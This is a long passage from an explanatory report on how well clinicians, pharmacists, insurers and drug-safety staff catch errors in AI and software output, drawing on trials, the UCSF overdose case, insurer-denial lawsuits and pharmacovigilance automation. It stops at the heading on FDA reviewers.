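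The trial does not show whether doctors did better or worse with flawed advice than they would have done without AI. If they would have scored 70% without it, even the group with errors in half its advice did slightly better for having it. If they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice lowered their score by almost seven points. Sánchez classes claims that rest on such trials as "signals", which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

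An earlier trial did have a group without AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Barone and colleagues report that, among its 50 participants, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If sound advice added as little in Lahore, most of the 14-point difference there would be harm from the planted errors. But the trials differed in their doctors, their cases and how the doctors received the advice, so this comparison is only a reason to lean towards that reading.

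The misinformation explanation also has to account for the reasons the Lahore doctors had to doubt ChatGPT. Doctors have little reason to doubt the facts in a referral letter, but these doctors had just spent 20 hours learning that language models make mistakes. They also had other references at hand and didn't have to consult ChatGPT.

A hospital that relies on doctors to stop a model's errors has the same problem whichever explanation is right, because the doctors let many of the errors through. But the explanation affects the choice of remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, a reminder that the machine can fail might help, and Qazi's group has since tested a nudge of that general kind. If any wrong suggestion distorts a doctor's thinking, it would make more sense to hide the suggestion until the doctor has formed a view. The comparison with a mistaken colleague also leaves out scale,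 since a model used across a hospital can mislead every team in the same way, not just one team at a time.

### A copilot with a hidden control

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured what the Lahore trial could not. The "copilot" listens to a consultation, transcribes it and displays possible diagnoses while the doctor and patient are still talking. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose 40 difficult cases.

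In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor could see the copilot's suggestions. In the other 120, the copilot ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. These hidden suggestions show how often a doctor makes the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its answer.

| What the copilot rated highly likely | Doctor's first diagnosis agreed, suggestion visible | Doctor's first diagnosis agreed, suggestion hidden | Difference |
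|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 16.5 points |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 17.6 points |

(The second row assumes that the copilot was right in every consultation that the researchers did not count as wrong.)

Doctors made the suggested mistake in 57% of cases when they saw the bad advice, but they also made it in about 40% of such cases when the advice was hidden. Only the difference can count as deference. After adjustment it was 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so chance could account for it. Cusacovich and colleagues call it a possible signal of over-reliance.

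Comparing the two rows also suggests that the doctors couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, which should worry anyone who counts on review. Seeing a suggestion moved them towards it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The samples are small, and a larger study might find some ability to tell the difference, but there is no sign of it in these numbers.

The doctors still did better with the copilot, because more of its suggestions were right than wrong. They included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without (both adjusted). Their first answer was correct in 56.4% of consultations with suggestions and 50.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with suggestions.

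The benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter, the copilot appeared to lower accuracy by 7.7 points. Doctors who already had the right answer may have changed it after seeing the copilot's output, but the drop could also come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They judged how easy a case was by how well doctors had done on it without the copilot. If those doctors were merely lucky on a case, it would look easy, and the doctors with the copilot would then seem to do worse on it.

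The results may differ partly because the copilot's errors were its own, whereas the researchers in Lahore planted theirs. A model's natural mistakes tend to occur in hard cases, which doctors also get wrong, so there are fewer correct answers for bad advice to change. A planted error can occur in a case that the doctor would have solved easily. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate the harm that each real error does, but they don't necessarily do so. NHS mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they used it than when they read without it.

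At least one author was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot, but the adjudicators did not know which suggestions the doctors had seen. The doctors worked from home in quiet conditions and could not look anything up. The copilot ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and was wrong in more than a third of the consultations. A current model would probably be wrong less often, even on cases this hard.

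### Messages that doctors send under their own names

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The patient writes through an online portal, the model drafts a reply, and a doctor edits and sends it.

Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor reviewed 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs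 of diabetic ketoacidosis.

The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. If they introduced no errors into the correct drafts, the review formula gives a final error rate of about 15%, down from 22% in the unreviewed drafts. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

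The doctors missed a life-threatening emergency about as often as a typo. At least 13 of the 20 missed each of the four errors, and the average was only slightly higher, so the rates must have been similar. Medical Economics reports that only five doctors noticed the missing ketoacidosis.

The same article reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. They may have softened the tone or shortened a sentence instead. An edited draft is therefore not proof that a doctor checked the medicine.

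The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show how many of the misses the drafts caused. A doctor unaware of the latest vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice without AI too. Doctors seem less likely to have missed the child's ketoacidosis without a draft, because they would have had to consider what was wrong with the child before replying. A draft makes that question seem already answered. The sample was also small, and the doctors were not replying to real patients.

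Clinicians appear to be choosier in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, a New York University study found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, but reviewing and editing could cancel out that gain.

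This does not mean that clinicians in live use catch more errors. Pilots commonly measure clinicians' changes to a draft by "edit distance", roughly the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent. By this measure, rewriting a stiff greeting can count for more than correcting a drug name, which may take only one letter, even though the new greeting does not improve safety.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) sorts the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes and 67 narrower elements, which can be used to check what a draft contains or lacks. The paper also notes that a draft saves doctors no time if they have to rewrite much of it, and that patients get the errors if doctors send a poor draft unedited.

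Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a later and much larger comparison of AI drafts with real replies. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and used them to evaluate drafts from six models. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) quotes the Dartmouth computer scientist Sarah Preum, who says AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one," and reports that the drafts often lacked clinical context.

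Errors of context are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss, because the draft alone may not reveal them. The systematic review that covers Kaur's comparison also describes a test by Tse and colleagues of replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other adult had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this only 76% of the time. A reply that mistakes a mother for her teenage son may still be medically accurate, so the doctor will notice the mistake only by checking the original message, a step that a ready-made draft makes tempting to skip.

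### Notes of a visit

An ambient scribe is AI software that records a consultation and writes the visit note. The recording may no longer be available when the doctor reviews the note, and even if it is, the doctor has to check the note from memory unless someone plays the recording back.

For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just used a scribe for the first time, with actors as patients. One reported that the software had recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. Another was pleased that a plain question about hearing voices had become "denied auditory hallucinations" in the note. The researchers were more wary, because the phrase implies that the doctor tested for the symptom, and a scribe might write it even when nobody had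 asked.

An invented denial, where the note falsely records that the patient denied something, is one of the hardest errors to catch. It is short and conventional, and psychiatric notes are full of real denials. It may also do more harm than leaving the topic out, because the next doctor will see no need to ask about it.

The scribe in Dubai did make some omissions easier to notice. It filled in a standard template and marked the parts of the assessment that the doctor had left out, such as the patient's forensic history. These marks only cover topics on the template, so they don't help a doctor notice that the software dropped a remark the patient made in passing.

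Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, spoke to ten first-year doctors in Ireland after simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. One had seen the AI scribe turn Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, into an "axial dressing". The doctors also named misspelled drugs, wrong doses and vague follow-up times as risks, and agreed that somebody had to review every note. A doctor signing a note seems more likely to miss a wrong but ordinary dose than a phrase like "axial dressing", which is obviously out of place.

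Neither interview study counted errors or measured how much the doctors edited. One psychiatrist guessed, after a single session, that the AI did 90% of the work and left 10% for editing. Hospitals' records of edits would not be enough to find the errors that doctors miss, because that requires comparing the signed note with the recording.

Studies of related tasks give some idea of how well language models handle clinical text. In one study cited by Barone and colleagues, ten physicians compared summaries of clinical text by language models with summaries by medical experts. They rated the model's summary as equivalent in 45% of comparisons, better in 36% and worse in the remaining 19%. In another study, Hier and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract signs and symptoms from 100 notes on patients with multiple sclerosis. Averaged over 17 categories, it found 92.1% of what human annotators had marked.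 Only 73.4% of what it reported matched the annotators' list, but when the researchers checked again, they found that some of the apparent inventions were in the notes and the annotators had missed them. A doctor who deletes an unfamiliar line from an AI-written note may likewise be removing something the patient said.

The doctors in Ireland expected the scribe to save time partly by changing who checks the notes. One suggested that a single intern could check and print the notes for a whole round, freeing the others for urgent work. Another liked that a doctor who had missed part of a round could log in and read what the team had decided. Both uses are sensible in a busy hospital, but if the intern was not at the bedside, nobody who reads the notes before they are filed will remember what the patient said.

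## What do records from hospitals, pharmacies and insurers show?

Hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, unlike experimenters, rarely know the right answer to every case, so their records mostly show what people approved or dismissed. Doctors override about four in five drug-interaction warnings, and doctors at one US insurer reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials. Much of the software behind these figures is simpler than the AI in the experiments, and some of it is not AI at all.

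### One overdose, three approvals

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy swallowed 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at the university, interviewed people involved and traced the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The hospital's software was an electronic health record with dose alerts, not AI.

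According to Salber's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to correct the boy's order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the system recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That dose is one tablet per kilogram, so the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg. Salber writes that the system defaulted to the unit last used, while EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, says it defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. The boy's weight fits EyeWorld's version but doesn't rule out Salber's.

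An alert warned the resident about the dose. She was used to alerts. *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book on O'Reilly's site, reports that even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours sets one off. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). EyeWorld adds that she had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children waiting. She assumed this alert mattered as little as the others and clicked out of it.

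The order then went back to the pharmacist. The hospital did not let any order pass straight from a doctor to a nurse, and *The Pharmacist*, the next chapter, explains that he had to sign off every medication order for the children's service. He had asked for 160, the order now said 160 above a doctor's signature, and he too ignored his alert. In a talk reported in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), Wachter argued that the staff saw what they expected to see. They noticed the correct number but missed the wrong unit.

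A robot packed the tablets. Wachter points out that a person counting out 38½ tablets might have asked a question.

The last check was a nurse with ten months at the hospital, who was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and had only given Septra as a liquid or through a drip. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had no reason to object. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

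The nurse had a doubt and checked, but the scan only showed her what was in the order, which contained the error she was trying to rule out. The pharmacist's check had a similar weakness because he was reviewing a number he had supplied himself.

At UCSF, each person had reason to think that someone better placed had already checked, so the three approvals gave much less protection than three independent checks would have. If three people each miss one overdose in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past them all when they judge independently, but one in ten does when the second and third rely on the first.

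The case also combines two failures that researchers usually study separately in experiments. The staff accepted a wrong dose and dismissed correct warnings about it. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, the system flagged the dose each time, and each time a person decided to keep it. One extreme case can't show how often this happens, and Wachter himself thinks computers have made care safer overall.

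### How often clinicians override alerts

Medication alert software checks the orders doctors write and shows a warning if it finds a problem. Hospitals have logged the results for more than 20 years.

In the most recent pooled estimate, clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The estimate comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a meta-analysis posted as a preprint before peer review.

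An override can be appropriate. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk. Researchers review the patient's chart to decide whether the doctor had a good reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for an average to mean much.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a peer-reviewed review of 23 studies, shows that the share of overrides that were appropriate varied by type of alert. It ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, from 43.9% to 88.8% for dose alerts, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

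Different standards probably account for some of this spread. Within each study, the people judging the charts agreed closely with each other. However, the review includes two studies of dose alerts in intensive care, both led by Wong and carried out over almost the same months. Clinicians overrode nearly the same share of alerts in both (93.0% and 96.8%), but reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 43.9% in the other. The alerts may have differed too, but it is hard to believe they differed enough to explain this gap.

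A hospital can truthfully report that nearly nine in ten overrides were appropriate even though its doctors rejected most of the alerts they should have heeded. In the more favourable result, clinicians overrode 930 of 1,000 dose alerts, and about 826 of those overrides were appropriate. They should have heeded the other 104 alerts. They accepted only 70. If all 70 deserved acceptance, clinicians dismissed 104 of the 174 alerts worth heeding, or 60%. If some of the 70 were false alarms, the share was higher. On the less favourable figures, clinicians dismissed at least 94% of the alerts they should have heeded.

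Most ignored warnings probably do no harm, since many patients tolerate a risky drug combination. But all five studies in the 2020 review that looked at harm from medicines found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

Alerts still appear to be worth having. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review for AHRQ, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication decision support reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they prevent harm. Clinicians can ignore most alerts and still make fewer mistakes, because the alerts they act on are sometimes important. AHRQ also attributes much of the benefit of electronic ordering to standard doses and legible prescriptions, which don't depend on alerts.

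### How false alarms teach people to dismiss true ones

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites one hospital where the monitors at 66 intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month, and a study of US veterans' clinics where primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. AHRQ says the vast majority of medication alerts are clinically inconsequential, so ignoring them is usually the right decision.

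Suppose that one alert in 50 matters and a doctor gets 100 a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 17 minutes. A doctor who dismisses them all saves most of that time and is right about 98 of them. The two mistakes may have no visible effect, or may harm a patient weeks later in another department, so the doctor gets no feedback during the working day that would correct the habit.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the result as a kind of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook ones that could have prevented harm. Rao, an eye surgeon, told EyeWorld that he uses the antibiotic ofloxacin for almost all his cataract patients and sees the same sort of irrelevant alert five to ten times a day. He knows where to click to dismiss it, and he worries that he would also dismiss a warning for a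 patient who was allergic to that class of antibiotics.

The evidence that clinicians override alerts out of habit is mixed. AHRQ also summarises *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), which examined the records of primary care clinicians. The clinicians overrode more alerts when a single patient triggered several, but their overall workload and repeated exposure to the same alert made no difference. If habit alone explained overrides, repetition should have increased them. Perhaps clinicians who receive several warnings about one patient can't tell which one is serious. That would be consistent with Seegert's account of the UCSF system, which could not distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

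Doctors' responses also vary with the strength of the alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one specialty hospital, sorted about 124,000 alerts into three levels and found that the system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings and 0.99% of those with reminders. The hospital reserved stronger alerts for some kinds of problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alert strength. Still, doctors ignored about 99 out of 100 reminders, so a safety case that counted those reminders as a check would greatly overstate the protection they provide.

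Doctors see an alert after they have made a decision, but they often see an AI recommendation before they have decided. This may be why they reject so many alerts but accept so much diagnostic advice. In both cases, the quickest response is to carry on, either by dismissing the alert or by accepting the recommendation, and doctors usually find that this turns out fine.

### Doctors who sign denials

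Insurers in the United States employ doctors to review claims, and many states require such a review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

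At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds, which is faster than the average in the documents.

Two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that the system, called PxDx, frequently denied medically necessary claims and that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and says it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster.

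The documents are strong evidence that doctors did not read the files, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's description is accurate, the software compared codes, and for many claims reading the patient's file might not have changed the decision. But in that case the doctor's approval added no medical judgement and left the software's error rate unchanged.

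The dispute over nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, concerns how much freedom reviewers had to disagree with it. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. The families of two people who had died sued the companies in 2023. Both people had belonged to UnitedHealth plans under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run federal health cover for older people. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the families' central allegation that the companies used an AI program to deny post-acute care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. Such care includes stays in a rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

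An investigation by the health news outlet STAT preceded the suit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a reviewer could hardly disagree with the algorithm and still meet it. If it applied only to the average across patients, reviewers had more room to disagree, because longer stays could offset shorter ones.

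UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The judge later refused to split discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according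 to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The case was still at this stage in the second half of 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence that the case should be treated as a class action. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add the defence that courts may not second-guess insurance rates filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised it months earlier. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want to recover part of the premiums members paid.

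None of these rulings decides whether UnitedHealth's doctors exercised real judgement. The documents may eventually show how often the doctors departed from the tool's projection, but the court could resolve the contract claims without calculating a miss rate.

### Human review in Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely requires prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment. Prior authorisation is common in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it in traditional Medicare on 1 January 2026 through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The six pilot states are Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to Think Global Health.

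Private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS says that a qualified clinician must review every denial, but the digital-rights group EFF argues that little is known about the AI systems and has sued for the records. The rule requires human review where a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment, but it would not catch an AI system that wrongly approved useless procedures, even though the programme is meant to reduce waste.

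The companies also have a financial interest in the result because CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from reduced spending, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CMS believes this will reward correct decisions, not denials. It plans to monitor denials, cut payments to companies whose work is deficient and remove companies if necessary. Whether that is enough depends on how well CMS can recognise wrong denials, which requires someone to examine the cases again.

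Early figures from the pilot cover delays in approval. The office of Senator Cantwell of Washington state published data from the University of Washington's medical system for April 2026. Urgent approvals that used to take one day and standard approvals that used to take three were both taking 15 to 20 days. These delays don't show that clinicians read requests carefully, since a request may spend nearly all of that time in a queue. To assess clinician review, CMS would have to publish how often clinicians reversed a denial that the AI had recommended, how long they spent on each case and how many of the denials they upheld were later overturned on appeal. Members of the US House of Representatives have written to the head of CMS asking for more data on the pilot.

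### Why records seldom show a failure of review

When a doctor signs an AI draft that contains an error, the draft becomes the doctor's note. Unless the hospital also keeps the original draft, an investigator will find a doctor's mistake and no sign that software suggested it. The same is true when a doctor adopts a wrong diagnosis that an AI displayed on a screen. The investigator would need to know what the AI recommended, what the doctor looked at before agreeing, and what the right answer was.

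The reasons clinicians enter when they override an alert don't reliably show whether they considered the risk. One doctor told EyeWorld that they always enter "Benefit outweighs risk" when a recurring alert requires a justification. In the 2020 review, that phrase is among the common reasons for overriding dose alerts. Some clinicians who chose it had surely weighed the benefit against the risk, but their log entries look the same as those of clinicians who only wanted to close the alert.

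A record can even document a check that never took place. Salber describes a case without AI in which a friend countersigned a junior doctor's note using a standard template stating that he had examined the patient and agreed with the findings. She had gone into surgery before he could examine her. The false statement became a problem for him only because the surgery went badly. If it had gone well, the chart would still show two examinations.

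Investigators' categories can also obscure failures of clinician review. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, analysed 120 serious events linked to health IT between January 2010 and June 2013. According to The Hospitalist, 80% involved the human-computer interface, workflow and communication, or design or data problems in clinical content and decision support. The UCSF overdose would fit several of these categories. An analyst could reasonably file it under a badly chosen default unit, which would help whoever repairs the software, but the statistics would then not show that a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had approved the dose.

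Clinicians have their own reasons not to report such cases. A doctor who reports that he approved wrong advice from an AI is also admitting his own error, in a record that a future plaintiff might see. Developers, by contrast, want evidence that they gave a warning. AHRQ notes that developers have been reluctant to remove even trivial alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed and no alert appeared.

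Much of what is known about harm comes from outside routine reporting. AHRQ says few studies quantify the harm from alert fatigue, and only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes. A newspaper, the Boston Globe, linked more than 200 deaths over five years to unheeded alarms on patient monitors. A low count of incidents in which a clinician approved harmful AI output would therefore be weak evidence that such approvals are rare.

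Cases where doctors wrongly reject good AI advice are even harder to find. If a doctor rejects a correct suggestion and the patient gets worse, the illness is usually a sufficient explanation, so nobody has a reason to look up what the software recommended.

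## How is AI output reviewed in drug safety, and do the reviewers defer to it?

Drug companies and regulators use software to find, sort and code reports of suspected side effects, and trained staff check much of its output. No published experiment appears to have measured how often those staff miss the software's errors. The closest evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where safety reviewers accepted a tool that finds duplicate reports, because they could easily check its suggestions, but resisted one that judged whether a drug had caused a reaction. Such caution helps reviewers reject wrong advice they see, but it doesn't help when the software has already removed a report from their view, which may be the larger danger in drug safety.

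### One report, from intake to signal

An individual case safety report (ICSR) describes one patient's suspected reaction to a medicine. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes guidance on drug safety, divides the handling of an ICSR into collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and forwarding to other databases. Researchers have built AI for each stage, though much of it is still experimental.

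Suppose a nurse emails a drug company about a 58-year-old man who "went yellow" nine days after starting a new blood-pressure drug. The hospital "kept him in for two nights". He stopped taking the drug and recovered. Yellow skin can be a sign of liver injury, and the hospital stay makes this a serious case under drug-safety rules.

Someone first has to notice that the nurse's email is a safety report. CIOMS describes software that screens social media posts and scientific articles for possible side effects, and a company could screen its mail the same way. Staff then read what the software selects. If the software files the email under general enquiries, nobody opens a case, so there is nothing for the later checks to review.

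Once a case is open, software can copy the patient's age, the dose, the dates and the outcome from the email into a database. In the quality review, a person compares these entries with the original. Suppose the software swaps two dates, so that the record shows the man's skin turning yellow nine days before his first tablet. The record still looks complete, but the drug now appears to be ruled out as the cause, and a reviewer will see the mistake only by going back to the email. Software that removes personal details can also lose medical information. CIOMS gives the example of "AF", which may be a person's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. If the software wrongly treats it as initials, it deletes a heart condition from the report.

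FDA scientists have published some early figures on extraction. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, compared two language models on about 800 FDA reports in which people had marked the safety-relevant terms. They trained BioBERT, a small model, on 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. Llama-4, a much larger general-purpose model, received instructions but no training on the task. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of the terms a model picked out that were right) and recall (the share of the right terms that it found):

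F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BioBERT scored 0.54 and Llama-4 scored 0.42. On a second set, of vaccine reports, they scored 0.53 and 0.31. A model whose precision and recall are both 0.54 misses 46% of the terms it should find, and 46% of the terms it returns are wrong. The medical harm would be smaller than this suggests, because the scoring also penalised a model for marking a word too many or too few. Llama-4 was no longer a leading model when the paper appeared in August 2026, and Wu and colleagues offer the scores as an illustration, not a judgement on large models. But a company could not use output this inaccurate without checking it. Llama-4 also invented the positions of terms in the text, which slows checking, because the quickest way to verify a term is to look up the sentence it came from.

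The case next needs a standard term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that lets regulators count "went yellow" and "jaundice" together. Wu and colleagues cite ALIGN, a language-model system that assigns these terms with 87% to 90% accuracy. Some of the other codes are also acceptable, since several terms may fit the same phrase. "Skin discolouration" is a defensible code for "went yellow", so a reviewer who checks one code at a time may well approve it, but a colleague who later searches the database for liver problems will then not find the case.

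Triage determines how closely people review a case. The nurse wrote "kept him in" rather than "serious" or "hospitalised", and software that misses the meaning may file the case as non-serious. In an on-the-loop system, the case may then never reach a human reader. If staff find that the software is missing serious cases, CIOMS suggests that people review everything it labels non-serious until they understand the fault. But someone must first discover a missed case, and the missed cases are among the reports that people have stopped reading.

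Successful triage creates the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025), a review with the same title as the CIOMS report, cites a model that improved the detection of allergic reactions in hospital reports by 24% and cut manual review by 64%. Patients benefit from the better detection, but a human reviewer is now less likely to see any reaction the model misses.

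The man and his doctor may each report the same illness. Duplicate-detection software compares reports and proposes pairs that seem to describe one event. If it misses a pair, the database counts one man twice, which CIOMS considers to have little or no effect on patient safety. A false match can do more harm. Two men of similar age in the same hospital might develop jaundice on the same drug in the same month, and merging their reports would lose one of the two cases. CIOMS notes that an organisation may have the software flag more pairs when a person will review each one, and fewer when it removes duplicates automatically. After an automatic removal, reviewers see one ordinary case and have no reason to look for a second.

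In causality assessment, a medical reviewer then judges how likely it is that the drug caused the illness. The reviewer considers the timing, the man's other drugs and illnesses, and whether the reaction ended when he stopped taking the drug. Software can predict the answer or sort cases by how much useful information they contain. If it wrongly labels the man's case as impossible to assess, reviewers may leave it out when they study similar cases together.

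Finally, analysts look for signals, patterns suggesting that a drug may cause a reaction nobody has yet linked to it. Simple software has directed their attention since the late 1990s. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares a reaction's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all others:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the reaction, *b* is the number that do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If the blood-pressure drug has 200 reports, four of them about liver injury, and liver injury accounts for 1% of reports on other drugs, the ratio is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. If the software then miscodes one of the four cases as skin discolouration and wrongly removes another as a duplicate, two liver cases remain among 199 reports and the ratio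 falls to about 1. The drug no longer stands out, and an analyst who checks the calculation will find nothing wrong with it.

### No patient to reveal the mistake

In a clinic, the patient's later symptoms may reveal an AI error. If the software misses a brain haemorrhage, the patient may come back with a worse headache. A mother advised about a stomach virus may ring again when her child gets sicker. The clinician then has a reason to recheck the scan or the message.

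The drug-safety reviewer never meets the man with jaundice. He has recovered, and neither he nor the nurse knows how the company coded his case. The people at risk are those who take the drug later. If one of them develops liver injury, that patient's doctor cannot know that an earlier warning was lost.

Further reports may make up for a lost one, and usually will if the reaction is common. But regulators sometimes act on very few cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, came under suspicion after only a few patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection. A few reports were enough because the infection is very rare and the drug could plausibly cause it by suppressing the immune system. If software had misfiled two or three of those reports, recognition could have taken longer. Further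 reports also help less when the error is systematic, since software that misreads "kept him in" will do so every time a nurse writes it.

The reporter has one chance to notice a mistake, when the company writes back for more information. A nurse who receives questions about skin discolouration may reply that the man had jaundice. Companies have begun to use AI for these letters as well. CIOMS cites a 2025 study by Benaïche and colleagues of MyGenAssist, a ChatGPT-based tool for case documentation in a company's drug-safety department. It was a crossover study, meaning that the same people or tasks went through each of the conditions compared. It assessed the tool's efficiency, but a time saving would not show whether staff noticed when a draft contained the wrong question.

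### What FDA reviewers accepted and resisted

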